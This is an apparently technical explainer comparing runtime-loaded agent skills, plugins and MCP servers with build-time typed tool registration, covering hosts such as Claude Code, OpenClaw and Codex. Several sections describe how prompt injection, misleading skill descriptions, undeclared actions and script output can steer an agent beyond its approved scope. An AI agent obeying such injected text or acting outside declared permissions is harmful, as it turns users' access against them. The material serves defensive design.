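# Skills and plugins for AI agents: loading code at runtime or checking typed tools at build time

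## What agents load, and when it can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Coding agents open files, edit them and run tests; office agents search mail or update a customer database. The model produces only text, so an agent's abilities come from the software around it, and people add to that software in two main ways. Runtime loading adds instructions or code after developers have built the program that runs the agent, often from a marketplace (a public catalogue such as ClawHub or skills.sh). With typed registration, a developer declares each function in source code, with types for its inputs and result, and a compiler or build tool checks the declarations at build time, before the program ships.

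### How an agent acts

The host is the program that runs the agent. It holds the permissions, stores the conversation and selects what to load. A tool is a function that the host can call at the model's request, with arguments the model writes.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, describes tool use as a loop. The host sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The host runs the function and sends the conversation back with the result attached. The model then requests another tool or writes its final answer.

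Suppose a user asks about invoice 4417. The model requests a tool called `find_invoice` with that number, the host queries the database and returns "unpaid, due 3 March", and the model writes a reply. The model receives only the tool's schema and result, without access to the database or the tool's code, so it can't distinguish a tool whose code matches its description from one whose code doesn't.

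### Tools, skills, plugins and servers

The simplest extension is a tool written in the host's source code, so it ships with the host and runs inside it. The other kinds come from outside that code.

A skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates, but a skill doesn't have to include any code. If there are scripts, the agent runs them through a tool it already has, usually a command line, and they get whatever access that tool has. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that the same skill runs inside a sandbox (an environment that restricts what code can reach) on Anthropic's hosted service, but with the user's full local privileges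 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Any assessment of a skill's safety therefore depends on the host that runs it.

A plugin is a package that extends the host itself. In Claude Code, it can bundle skills, connections to outside servers and hooks, which are commands that the host runs at fixed events such as the end of every edit. Anthropic warns that anything a plugin runs has the user's privileges. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, goes further by loading native plugins inside the host's process, according to its *Plugin internals*. OpenClaw therefore treats them as trusted code, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a security advisory from March.

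An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools over the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets any host connect to any such server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) allows a server to be a local process or a remote service. The host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only what that server needs. A remote server's code never reaches the user's machine, which limits the damage it can do there but also means the user can't read the code there.

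Unlike the other things agents load, a skill is mainly text for the model to interpret, and the model may misinterpret it or not follow it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* describes "never edit this file" in a skill as a request, and a hook that blocks the edit as enforcement.

### Prompt injection, ambient authority and type checking

Prompt injection happens when a model follows text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, as if it were an instruction from its user. Li and colleagues explain why this weakness is hard to remove by comparing it to a similar one that databases once had. A well-built database query sends the command and the user's data separately, so the data can't become part of the command. A language model reads instructions and data together as text in one context. Skills make the problem worse because they consist of instructions by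 design, and a malicious instruction has the same form as a useful one.

Ambient authority is the set of permissions that any code or instruction in a session can use without being granted each one. A script started from a user's terminal can ordinarily read every file that the user can read, including files it does not need. Ambient authority makes prompt injection a bigger problem, since an injected instruction can do harm only with powers that the agent already has. Li and colleagues describe a closely related "consent gap" in skills, where the user approves a skill based on its description, but the approval then covers anything the host lets the agent do, in all later sessions. The main alternative to ambient authority is to give code a capability, an unforgeable value that grants one specific power, such as writing to one folder.

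Static type checking examines a program without running it. The compiler works out what kind of value each expression produces and rejects the program where the kind is wrong. Here is a small case in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript:

```ts
declare function deleteFolder(path: string, evenIfFull: boolean): void;

deleteFolder("drafts", "no");
```

The compiler rejects the last line because `"no"` is text and the function expects true or false. Plain JavaScript has no such check and treats any non-empty text as true, so a typical implementation would have deleted the folder and everything in it.

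The same compiler accepts `deleteFolder("thesis", true)` because the types match, but it cannot check whether that is the right folder to delete. An agent's model also writes the arguments while the program is running, after compilation, so the host must check them against the schema at each call.

### Seven moments for a check

An extension passes through a series of moments at which somebody could inspect it, and the information available differs at each.

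| Moment | What is available to inspect | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The author's text and code | Whether the instructions keep to their stated purpose |
| Building | Source code and the types of every declared tool | The arguments the model will write; anything that loads later |
| Publishing | The finished package and the publisher's account | Who will install it, and beside which other extensions |
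| Installing | The exact files, the host and its permissions | What users will ask for; what a script will download |
| Session start | The active extensions, their names and descriptions | Which of them the model will use |
| Each call | The tool, its actual arguments, the conversation so far | What the call will return |
| Each update | The old version and the new one | Whether the earlier approval still fits |

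An early check covers every future run and adds no work at runtime, but it can't account for the details of a specific run. A late check examines the actual arguments on the machine running the action, but the host has to repeat it each time and delay the action until it finishes.

Skills get little checking when they are written. The standard's own validator confirms that the SKILL.md header is valid and that the name follows the rules, but it does not examine the content of the instructions. Li and colleagues argue that no tool could prove at this stage that the instructions stay within the skill's purpose, because the proof would need a precise statement of that purpose, and a one-paragraph description is not precise enough.

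Checks at publication used to be stricter. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, each came with a typed list of permitted operations, ran on the provider's servers and had to pass a review before entering the store. Li and colleagues find no mandatory review in MCP's distribution or in the major skill marketplaces. They explain that the stricter design did not last because plugins could not express procedures of many steps and took programming ability to write, whereas a skill requires only prose.

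A host can check a lot about a plugin at installation without running any code. OpenClaw validates the plugin's configuration using its manifest, a file that declares what the plugin contains and needs. For installs it manages, OpenClaw also records a digest, a short fingerprint of the plugin's files and their dependencies. Comparing digests later can show whether the files have changed, but not whether they were harmless when installed.

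For individual calls, the Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all inputs and recommends that hosts show the inputs to the user and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. It also instructs hosts not to trust a tool's annotations, such as notes on its behavior, unless they come from a trusted server. Less information is available about a skill's script. Li and colleagues note that the script's source normally never enters the model's context, so the model receives only the script's output.

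An extension should go through the earlier stages again whenever it is updated. An MCP server may change its list of tools over time. A skill's author may rewrite SKILL.md after users have approved it, and the format does not tie the approval to a version.

Typed registration relies mainly on the second row of the table, while runtime loading begins at the fourth, after the host is built. Real systems fall between these two. An MCP tool has a schema for its arguments, as a registered tool does, but it can appear mid-session. An OpenClaw plugin may arrive as TypeScript source, which the host compiles on the user's machine when it loads the plugin. A tool can also pass every build-time check and still be able to do nearly anything. For example, the function `run_command(text: string)` is well typed, but it will run any command the model writes.

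### Both designs in use

Both ends of the range see substantial use. Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that application developers define for their own logic, though it gives no figure and not every such tool has types in its source code. At the other end, several dozen agent products have adopted the skill format since its release in October 2025, and Li and colleagues report that marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of packages. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July. Automated builds download such kits repeatedly, so that figure measures activity rather than the number of users.

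The most detailed evidence on when an agent's tools are decided comes from *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each at one recorded version. Six define all their tools at the start and keep them: Agentless, AutoCodeRover, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools and Aider, though Aider gives its model no callable tools. SWE-agent and OpenHands choose a set based on their configuration and keep it for the whole attempt. Prometheus assigns a fixed set to each stage of the work; for example, the stage that verifies a fix can only run commands.

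The remaining four change their tools during a session. Cline connects and disconnects MCP servers as it runs, and OpenCode accepts custom tools, plugins and MCP servers. Gemini CLI can start an outside program that prints new tool definitions. OpenAI's Codex CLI goes furthest by rebuilding its whole tool list for every request to the model, so the available tools could in principle change with each request.

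The six-to-four split is between agents with fixed tool lists and agents whose lists can change, which is a separate question from whether a compiler has checked the code behind the tools. All six agents with fixed lists are written in Python, which does not enforce types before a program runs unless developers add a separate checker, and Rombaut did not study whether they had. Codex CLI, which has the most changeable list of all, is written in Rust and TypeScript, whose compilers check types. An agent with a short, fixed list can still have broad powers. For example, mini-swe-agent has one tool, a command line, and does everything through it.

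The split seems to depend on what the agents are used for. Five of the six fixed agents were built for benchmarks or as a baseline for them, and benchmark runs have to be repeatable. The four changeable agents are interactive programs for working developers, and they are four of the five most popular in the sample by GitHub stars. Rombaut chose the agents for variety and left out those with unpublished source code, such as Claude Code, so the proportions can't be generalized to all agents.

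In *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, a later comparison, Dai (2026) examined three hosts built on openly opposed principles, reading them in August. DeepAgents, from LangChain, comes with many features already wired in. Pi, from Earendil, starts with four tools and leaves the rest to extensions. DSH, from DeepSeek, consists of about 230 plugins, and even its main loop can be replaced from a configuration file. All three offer explicit points for attaching extensions. They also put only each skill's name, description and path in the model's context at first, and read the full text on demand. Despite their different principles, all three normally add knowledge by loading it at runtime.

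DSH, DeepAgents and Pi differ in how they confine agents. DSH runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and stops with an error if the sandbox is unavailable. DeepAgents relies on permission rules, human approval and paid remote environments. Pi has no sandbox and leaves users to set up a container themselves. The agreement among the three is limited evidence, because one analyst, Dai, studied only these cases and read DSH less closely than the other two. They are also not three independent discoveries, since DSH reuses a package from Pi. The difference in sandboxing is easier to rely on because it concerns what each program does. DSH's documentation openly describes a function that restricts which tools the model sees as "a visibility composition, not a permission boundary". The session may still be able to do what a hidden tool does.

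## How an agent loads a skill or plugin while it runs

Take a skill that drafts reminders for unpaid invoices. Its folder contains a script, `scripts/overdue.py`, and this SKILL.md file:

```markdown
---
name: overdue-invoices
description: Lists unpaid invoices and drafts reminders. Use for questions about late payments.
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python3:*)
---

1. Run scripts/overdue.py on the ledger that the user names.
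2. Draft one reminder for each customer in the output.
3. Show the drafts to the user. Do not send them.
```

The lines between the dashes are the header, which the host reads. Everything below is the body, which the author wrote for the model. A skill folder on disk takes effect only after the host finds it and lists it in the prompt, the model selects it, the body enters the conversation, and the script runs.

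### The host finds the folder

According to Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for host developers, a host usually looks for skills in the user's open project and home folder. If both contain a skill with the same name, the host uses the project's copy. Projects, and any skills in them, often come from strangers, so the guide suggests that hosts load project skills only if the user has marked the folder as trusted, but it leaves that choice to each host.

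The host then checks the file's format. The Agent Skills specification limits a name to 64 characters and a description to 1,024. The guide advises hosts to load a skill with an overlong name and log a warning, and to skip a skill only if it has no description or an unreadable header. Claude Code is more lenient. According to Anthropic, it loads a skill with an unreadable header as if no fields were set, and it ignores any field it doesn't recognize without reporting an error. So if an author misspells a field meant to restrict the skill, the restriction doesn't apply.

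OpenClaw also checks whether the machine can run a skill. OpenClaw's *Skills* explains that an author can list the programs, environment variables and operating system a skill needs, and the host leaves the skill out if the machine lacks any of them. In project folders, the host also rejects links that lead outside the folder it is searching, unless the user has allowed the target. These checks don't cover what the skill's instructions ask the agent to do, and OpenClaw's developers tell users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them first.

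OpenAI's *Agent Skills* describes the same sequence for Codex. The three hosts differ in several details that affect which text the model ends up with:

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the host looks in a project | `.claude/skills` in the starting folder and its parents; in lower folders once the model opens a file there | `skills` and `.agents/skills` in the agent's workspace | `.agents/skills` in the current folder and its parents |
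| Two skills with the same name | Location decides which one the short command runs | The workspace copy replaces the others | Both can appear |
| Too many skills for the prompt | Drops descriptions, least-used skills first | Leaves some skills out, but the model can search for them | Shortens descriptions, then leaves skills out |
| A skill file changes mid-session | Takes effect in the same session | Takes effect on the next turn | Usually takes effect automatically; sometimes needs a restart |

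### The model chooses from descriptions

When a session starts, the host puts each skill's name and description into the prompt, before any other part of the skill and even if the session never uses it. Agent Skills estimates that these take up 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill. Li and colleagues find no mechanism that checks whether a description matches the skill's instructions.

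Claude Code cleans the text of one group of skills, those it downloads from the user's claude.ai account. Anthropic says Claude Code removes control characters and escapes angle brackets so that a description can't imitate the host's formatting. This protects the structure of the prompt, but it doesn't change a misleading description written in ordinary English.

The model then decides whether a skill is relevant. Most hosts rely on its judgment rather than on keyword matching, so when a user asks "who still owes us money?", the model can pick `overdue-invoices` even though the question shares no important word with the description. Relying on the model's judgment also lets the skill's author influence the choice. Li and colleagues note that an author can word a description so that the model selects the skill for the most valuable tasks.

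Users can take this decision away from the model. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, the header field `disable-model-invocation` removes a skill from the model's list, but users can still run the skill by typing a command. Codex has an equivalent setting. OpenClaw's users can also give each agent a list of permitted skills. Like hiding tools in DSH, this controls only what the model sees, and OpenClaw warns that it does not stop an agent with command-line access from using other skills.

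### The body enters the conversation

In the simplest hosts, the model opens SKILL.md with the same tool it uses for any other file. Other hosts provide a dedicated tool that takes a skill's name and returns its text. According to Agent Skills, a dedicated tool lets the host ask for the user's consent, enforce permissions and record which skills the model opened. The host can also restrict the name in the tool's schema to skills that exist, so the model can't request an invented one. Claude Code loads all its skills through one existing tool, called Skill, and the user can write rules that allow or deny particular skills.

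The host checks the skill's name here and passes the body to the model as the author wrote it. Li and colleagues argue that the text then has the same authority as the system prompt, the instructions a host gives the model before the user's first message, and that nothing marks it as untrusted. Models differ in how they resolve a conflict between a skill and the user's request.

In Claude Code, activating a skill can also run code before the model reads the skill's text. Anthropic documents a syntax for placing shell commands in SKILL.md. The host runs each command while it prepares the text and replaces the command with its output, so the model receives only the output. A skill for reviewing changes, for example, can arrive with the current changes already included. The host first checks each command against the user's permission rules. If the check doesn't allow a command, the host abandons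 the whole skill, except in the automatic mode described below. An administrator can switch the feature off, and Claude Code never runs these commands on the user's machine for skills downloaded from a claude.ai account.

### The script runs

To follow the first instruction in the example, the model calls the command line tool with `python3 scripts/overdue.py` and the name of the ledger. The host checks this command against the permission rules, then runs it, asks the user, or refuses. The rules match the text of the command and not the contents of `overdue.py`, so the host treats a script that lists invoices the same way as one that also copies the user's passwords.

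In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides most permission prompts instead of the user, and Anthropic starts sessions in this mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Prompts are also rarer when the agent only reads a skill's files. Agent Skills advises hosts to exempt skill folders from read prompts so that the user isn't interrupted for every reference document.

A script with the user's access can also do harm that lasts beyond the session. Li and colleagues point out that a skill with write access can change files such as AGENTS.md, which many agents read at startup as standing instructions, and so alter sessions that don't use the skill.

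An API key (a password for an online service) may be exposed even where a sandbox exists. OpenClaw lets a user attach a key to a skill, and the host adds it to its own environment variables for the length of the run. The key does not reach the sandbox, but programs normally inherit the environment of the program that starts them. Unless the host removes the key, other commands that it starts outside the sandbox during that run could read it.

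### What "allowed-tools" does

The Agent Skills specification defines this field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", although the field's name suggests a limit. It also describes the field as experimental and warns that support varies between hosts. The programmer Willison (2025) cited the field when he called the specification "quite heavily under-specified".

Anthropic says that in Claude Code the model can use the listed tools without an approval prompt, and that every other tool remains callable under the user's normal settings. The approval ends when the user sends the next message, although the skill's text stays in the conversation. In the example, `Read` and `Bash(python3:*)` remove the prompts for reading files and for running commands that begin with `python3`. The header wouldn't stop the model from sending the reminders with a mail tool.

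Even as an approval, the second entry is broader than its author probably intended. Python can run any program, so approving every command that begins with `python3` allows far more than one script that lists invoices. Claude Code also supports approving only the exact command, which would be much narrower but still wouldn't limit what the script contains.

A skill's author writes the approval, and the user may never read it. Claude Code applies the field even to skills in a project folder that the user hasn't marked as trusted. The field can approve the shell commands that run when the skill activates, so one file can contain both a command and the permission for it. Anthropic advises users to review this field in any repository before running Claude Code there. The user's rules that deny a command or require a prompt still override the field, and a company can make Claude Code ignore it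 in personal and project skills.

Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, that does remove tools while a skill is active, again until the next message. This helps prevent mistakes, since an author who wants the invoice skill never to send mail can remove the mail tool instead of relying on the third instruction. The field doesn't protect against a hostile author, who would leave it out, and it isn't part of the open standard.

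Li and colleagues describe the gap using sets. Let *A* be all the actions the agent can take and *Dᵢ* the actions that skill *i* declares in its description and header. Neither the specification nor the `allowed-tools` field requires hosts to confine a skill to *Dᵢ*, so the skill can also lead the agent to take any action in *A* \ *Dᵢ*, the set of actions it never declared. For the invoice skill, *Dᵢ* is reading files, running Python and drafting text, while *A* might include sending mail and deleting folders. They also report that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read `allowed-tools` at all. The same header can therefore remove prompts in one host and do nothing in another.

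### Why instructions and code need separate treatment

A skill's folder contains both code and instructions, which need different controls. A reviewer can run `overdue.py` on a test ledger, check its source for network access and confine it to a sandbox. The numbered instructions don't run as a separate process, so they can't be confined this way. Their effect depends on the model, the user's request and the rest of the conversation, and the agent carries them out with tools it already has. Even a perfect sandbox around the script would not stop the agent from sending the reminders through a mail tool outside the sandbox.

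A user who approves one kind also learns little about the other. SKILL.md shows that the agent should run a script but not what the script does, and the script alone doesn't show what the agent will do with the result. The two also interact. Li and colleagues warn that a script's output can carry a prompt injection even if SKILL.md contains none.

An agent can also lose instructions during a session, because hosts summarize the older parts of a conversation when it grows too long. Anthropic says Claude Code then keeps the first 5,000 tokens of each skill in use, up to 25,000 tokens for all of them, and may drop older skills entirely. The instruction "Do not send them" could be lost if it came near the end of a long file. Agent Skills advises hosts to protect skill text from summarization, because the agent continues without the missing instructions and produces no error.

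A rule that must always hold therefore belongs in code. OpenAI recommends that an MCP server provide the data, authorization and actions, and that the skill describe the workflow around them. If the mail server offers only a tool for saving drafts, and the agent has no other way to send mail, then no wording in SKILL.md can make the agent send the reminders. However, somebody has to write and maintain the server, which is work that skills were meant to avoid.

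### Plugins inside the host and tools outside it

A plugin for OpenClaw could do the same job with a tool of its own. OpenClaw's *Building plugins* shows the form of the registration, which for invoices might look like this:

```ts
api.registerTool({
  name: "list_overdue",
  description: "List invoices past their due date",
  parameters: Type.Object({ ledger: Type.String() }),
  async execute(_id, params) {
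    return readLedger(params.ledger); // the plugin's own code
  },
});
```

As in typed registration, the declaration produces a schema, and the plugin's author can check the code with a compiler before publishing it. But the host has already been built when it receives the plugin, usually as ready-to-run JavaScript. The user can rely on the author's compiler check only if they trust the author.

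The host reads the plugin's manifest, decides whether the plugin is enabled, and then loads its code, which registers its tools. Each tool must also appear in the manifest. OpenClaw skips a registration if it has no name, no function to run or no parameters, or if its name clashes with a built-in tool. By contrast, a skill in the workspace can replace a bundled skill of the same name, with a warning in the log. If an author marks a tool as optional, the user has to opt in before the host loads the plugin for it.

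None of these checks limits what `execute` does. The plugin's code runs inside the host's process, so it can use the host's memory, files and credentials, and it can call the operating system without going through `api`. OpenClaw states that its rules for managing plugins are not a sandbox. The manifest lists the tools the host should expect, but keeping to it depends on the author's honesty.

OpenClaw can replace a plugin without stopping the host. It checks the new version's metadata, holds back new agent runs and waits up to 60 seconds for current work to finish. Then it shuts down the old version, registers the new one and publishes its tools. If the work doesn't finish in time, the old version stays in service. If the new version fails before publication, OpenClaw tries to restore the old one. This process guards against broken updates, but a malicious update that starts correctly would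 still pass.

An MCP server is a separate program, so it can't read the host's memory, though a local one may still have the user's access to files, as Li and colleagues note. The host uses the server only through the tools it offers. The host requests the list of tools when it connects, and the protocol lets the server notify it later if the list changes, so the host can fetch it again.

Suppose an accounting server starts with `list_overdue` and adds `send_reminder` an hour later, when the user's account gains permission to send mail. The host fetches the new list and includes the second tool in its next request to the model, without a rebuild or restart. The host can validate the new schema and reject a call with a missing argument, but the schema can't show whether the description is accurate or whether the user wants the agent to send reminders, so the host has to decide whether to ask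 the user. A tool's description can also change while its name stays the same, and the model will follow the new wording on the next request.

An OpenClaw user has to trust a plugin's code with everything the host holds. Someone using a remote MCP server has to trust the server with the data in each call and any accounts it can reach. Both the plugin and the server can change what is available to the model during a session, and the compiler that built the host doesn't check those changes.

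### What runtime loading buys

The clearest benefit is that changes take effect quickly. A user can correct the second instruction in the invoice skill, and Claude Code will pick up the new text in the same session. A typed tool inside the host would need a new build and release. The person who knows how the company words its reminders can make the change, even if that person can't program. Bad edits take effect just as quickly, and so do changes that arrive after the user has approved a skill.

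The second gain is reuse across hosts. Many hosts search the shared folder `.agents/skills`, so a skill installed for one becomes available to the others. MCP does something similar for tools. Before MCP, according to Li and colleagues, connecting *M* applications to *N* tools could take *M* × *N* separate integrations. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, or *M* + *N* in all. For 10 applications and 20 tools, that is 30 integrations instead of 200.

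A skill's file format transfers between hosts better than its behavior does. Claude Code adds its own header fields, and Anthropic says that uploading a skill with these fields to claude.ai fails with an error. If the folder is copied to another host, a restriction such as `disallowed-tools` may stop working without an error, because it has no effect on a host that doesn't support it. Anyone who moves a skill has to check again what it can do.

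Runtime loading also saves space in the model's context. Agent Skills recommends keeping the body of SKILL.md under 5,000 tokens. Twenty skills of that length would take 100,000 tokens if the host loaded them all at the start. Loading only their names and descriptions takes 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and opening one skill adds at most another 5,000. The saving shrinks as the agent opens more skills, because their text usually stays in the conversation.

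Codex limits its list of skills to about 2% of the model's context, according to OpenAI. With a context of 200,000 tokens, that is 4,000 tokens, enough to list roughly 40 to 80 skills with descriptions of the usual length. If there are more, Codex shortens the descriptions, which leaves the model with less information for choosing a skill.

This saving comes from loading text on demand, which doesn't require a marketplace. Claude Code ships with its own skills, which Anthropic can test along with the program, and their text also enters the context only when they are used. A developer can therefore keep prompts short with a fixed set of skills.

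### Testing whether a skill helps

A skill can work as designed without improving the agent's results. The model may already be able to follow the procedure without the skill, or the extra text may worsen its output. Anthropic recommends measuring separately how often the model selects the skill when it should and whether the results improve when it does. If the description is weak, the model may select the skill too rarely even when its instructions are excellent.

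To test a skill, its author runs realistic requests with the skill on and compares the results with a baseline of the same requests with the skill off. Each run uses a fresh session because the conversation in which the author wrote the skill contains explanations that may be missing from the file. For the invoice skill, a grader could check whether the agent found every overdue invoice, drafted one reminder per customer and sent nothing.

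Anthropic offers two tools that automate this. One tests a whole plugin and can block a release if the score falls below a threshold. The other, skill-creator, runs each case in a clean context and records the pass rate, time and tokens with and without the skill. It can also compare two versions without telling the grader which is which. The documentation describes this method but gives no success rates from it, so it can't support a general claim that skills help.

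The results depend heavily on how the author builds the test. The plugin tool can write its own graders, and a grader that checks for steps listed in the skill will favor the runs that had the skill, whether or not the customer gets a better letter. Models also give different answers on different runs, so with a small set of requests, a rise from six successes in ten to seven could be chance.

Skills that models write for themselves need this comparison even more, because perhaps nobody who knows the task has read them. OpenClaw's Skill Workshop lets an agent save and update its own skills. Each change takes effect immediately. OpenClaw announces it and keeps the previous version, so the user can undo the change after noticing a problem. A tester could check whether such skills help by running the same tasks with no skill, with an expert's skill, and with the model's skill. Without the no-skill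 runs, the tester might see that the model's skill came close to the expert's but miss that both did worse than the agent alone.

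## How typed tool registration works at build time

With typed registration, a compiler can find some mistakes before the tool runs. It can't check a skill's instructions, which are in ordinary language, so the author can find out whether the skill works only by running it. After the compiler checks the developer's function, a library or build tool produces a schema, and the function goes into the host's tool registry, the list of tools that the model may call. The host then validates each call.

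### A refund written as a skill and as a typed tool

Suppose a shop's support agent may refund up to 50 euros and has to pass larger requests to a manager. As a skill, the ability needs a SKILL.md file and a short Python script:

```markdown
---
name: refund-order
description: Refunds an order. Use when a customer asks for money back.
---

1. Find the order number.
2. If the refund is over 50 euros, stop and ask a manager.
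3. Run scripts/refund.py with the order number and the amount in cents.
```

```python
import sys
from shop import pay_back

order_id, cents = sys.argv[1], int(sys.argv[2])
pay_back(order_id, cents)
```

The limit appears only in the second instruction, so it holds only as long as the model follows it. A typed version in TypeScript can put the limit in the schema:

```ts
const RefundArgs = Type.Object({
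  orderId: Type.String({ description: "Order number" }),
  cents: Type.Integer({ minimum: 1, maximum: 5000 }),
});

async function refundOrder(args: Static<typeof RefundArgs>): Promise<Receipt> {
  return payBack(args.orderId, args.cents);
}
```

`RefundArgs` is a schema written with TypeBox, a TypeScript library. `Static<typeof RefundArgs>` derives the matching TypeScript type, an object with a string and a number. `payBack` is the shop's own payment function.

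### What the compiler proves

The compiler checks `refundOrder` and everything in the program that calls it. It rejects the function if `payBack` expects the amount before the order number or returns something other than a `Receipt`. If a developer renames `cents` to `amount` in the schema, the derived type changes too, and the line that still uses `args.cents` no longer compiles. In the skill's unchecked Python script, similar mistakes show up only when the faulty line runs.

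These checks cover only the developer's code, because the arguments don't exist until the model calls the tool. The compiler can show that the function uses any arguments of its declared type consistently with that type, but it can't show that the model's arguments will fit the type. The host has to test them at each call, usually with the schema. The compiler's guarantee covers the call only if all arguments the schema accepts also fit the declared type.

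Another set, *R*, contains the correct calls for this customer. If the shop owes the customer 35 euros on order 8812, *R* contains only the call with that order number and an amount of 3,500 cents. A call for 3,600 cents is wrong, but it passes both the compiler and the schema because it is in both *S* and *T*.

In the refund example, *S* is much smaller than *T*. TypeBox gives `cents` the TypeScript type `number`, which covers 900,000 as well as 3,500. The maximum applies to the model's calls because the host validates them against the schema. If another part of the program calls `refundOrder` directly with 900,000 cents, the compiler accepts the call and the function issues the refund. A careful developer also checks the limit inside the function.

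### Where the schema comes from

In Go, a library can generate the schema from the type. zkit's *tools* (2026) documents one such library. The developer declares the arguments as a struct, a group of named fields, and a function called `SchemaFor` turns it into a schema. A field is required unless it is a pointer or interface, or is marked `omitempty`. Tags beside each field supply its description and, where needed, a list of permitted values. `SchemaFor` uses reflection, meaning the program inspects its own types while it runs. The compiler fixes the types at build time, but the program creates the schema only when it calls `SchemaFor`, typically at startup.

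The TypeScript compiler removes types from its output, so a program can't inspect them at runtime. TypeBox therefore works in the opposite direction, deriving the type from a schema, which survives compilation.

With the Rust library in agent_sdk_tools' *tools.rs*, the developer declares both a schema and a Rust type for a tool's input. According to the documentation, the schema is separate so that it can hold examples, descriptions and keywords for particular model providers. But the compiler doesn't check that the schema matches the type. If the schema names a field `amount` and the Rust type expects `cents`, the program still builds, but the model follows the schema and every call fails.

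A limit that exists only in such a schema is a more dangerous mistake, because it produces no error. The library validates the model's arguments by converting them into the Rust type, without checking them against the schema. The model would see a `maximum` of 5,000, but a larger value would still get through unless the Rust type or the function rejected it.

Python libraries can do all of this at runtime. *ToolRegistry* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes one that reads a function's type hints and documentation when the program registers the function, and builds a schema and a validator from them. Ding and Stevens report that the library cuts integration code by 60 to 80%, but that figure doesn't measure whether agents make fewer mistakes. Registration doesn't check the function's body, so it succeeds even if the hint is `int` and the body treats the value as text.

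OpenClaw may also change a schema before the model receives it. According to OpenClaw's *Tool plugins*, the host handles at most 128 levels of nesting and replaces anything deeper with a schema that accepts every value. For Google's Gemini models, OpenClaw removes the keyword that forbids extra fields. For OpenAI's models, it turns a nested object with no declared fields into one that rejects every field, even if the developer meant the object to accept any field. OpenClaw warns about many of these cases but still registers the tool.

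### Builds that describe an app's tools

A phone's assistant needs descriptions of what other companies' apps can do before any of those apps is running, so Apple and Google generate those descriptions during the build.

On Apple's systems, apps offer actions to Siri and system search through a framework called App Intents. Apple's *Get to know App Intents* explains that the build reads the app's Swift source code and stores a description of the actions inside the app, where the system can read it without running anything. According to a reply in the Swift forum thread *What are the compiler technologies that support the App Intents framework?*, the compiler outputs information about types and some values, and a second tool turns it into a folder named `metadata.appintents`. An action's title therefore has to be a constant, and the build reports an error if a developer uses a function call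 instead.

Apple's build can also find a missing tool. *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* demonstrates a chat app that adopts Apple's predefined form for sending messages but not the related form for drafting them. The build fails because Siri needs a draft when the user has to confirm a message before it is sent. Xcode, Apple's development program, then offers to generate the missing part. A type checker that looked only at the sending function would have found nothing wrong. Parameter values still arrive only when the app runs, and the runtime ensures that a required parameter has a value before the action starts.

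Android's equivalent is AppFunctions. Android Developers' *Add the AppFunctions API to your app* describes a compiler plugin that generates a service class and an XML schema from annotated functions, and can include the developer's code comments as descriptions for the agent. The guide warns that default values written in Kotlin don't apply when an agent calls the function, so a parameter declared as `limit: Int = 10` arrives as 0 if the agent omits it. A unit test that calls the function directly would use 10 and pass. The guide advises developers to test with omitted values, blank text, out-of-range numbers and synonyms such as "dollars" for "USD". It also recommends exposing only safe, non-destructive tasks, which would probably exclude refunds.

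The build fixes which functions an Android app declares, but the app can switch them on and off while it runs, for instance when a user gains access to a feature.

Quarkus, a Java framework for servers, makes a similar distinction. An older page of its extension documentation, Quarkiverse's *Agent and Tools*, describes tools as static by default and defined during the build phase. In the current documentation, Quarkiverse's *Function Calling*, a developer marks a Java method as a tool and lists the classes whose tools a given AI service may use. The developer can instead use a provider that selects tools for each request. The example provider offers a booking tool only if the user's message contains the word "booking". The compiler checks the booking method either way, but with a provider, whether the model receives the tool depends on the user's wording.

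### OpenClaw's build and validate commands

OpenClaw also has to identify a plugin's tools before it loads the plugin's code. Its `defineToolPlugin` function is for plugins that only add tools. To package the refund tool, a developer would pass this function the plugin's name, its description, and a list with one tool, `refund_order`, containing the schema and code above.

`npm run plugin:build` runs the TypeScript compiler, then a generator that writes the plugin's manifest from the declaration, so the developer doesn't have to update the manifest by hand. `npm run plugin:validate` rebuilds the plugin and confirms that the manifest loads, that its generated fields match the code, that it lists the declared tool names, and that the package points to the right compiled file. For automated builds, `openclaw plugins build --check` fails if the manifest is out of date instead of rewriting it.

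These commands prevent errors that occur when a developer renames a tool but forgets to update the manifest. Without that update, the host may not find the tool, or may attribute a registration error to the wrong plugin.

They protect little else. In OpenClaw's example, the manifest lists each tool's name but not its parameters or description. A developer could raise the refund limit from 5,000 to 500,000 cents, or rewrite the tool's description, and `--check` would still pass because the manifest would not change.

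The build determines even less about a factory tool, which the plugin creates at runtime using information about the current session. For example, a factory could omit the refund tool in a sandboxed session. The developer must declare the tool's name in advance, but the factory supplies the schema each time the host assembles its tools.

### Registries that close before the first request

Agent Platform, a TypeScript framework, has one of the strictest rules for adding tools to a host's registry. *ADR-0023* (2026), its record of the design decision, specifies that developers pass all tools to the registry when they construct it. The registry has no function for adding or removing tools afterwards, so an operator has to redeploy the program to change the set.

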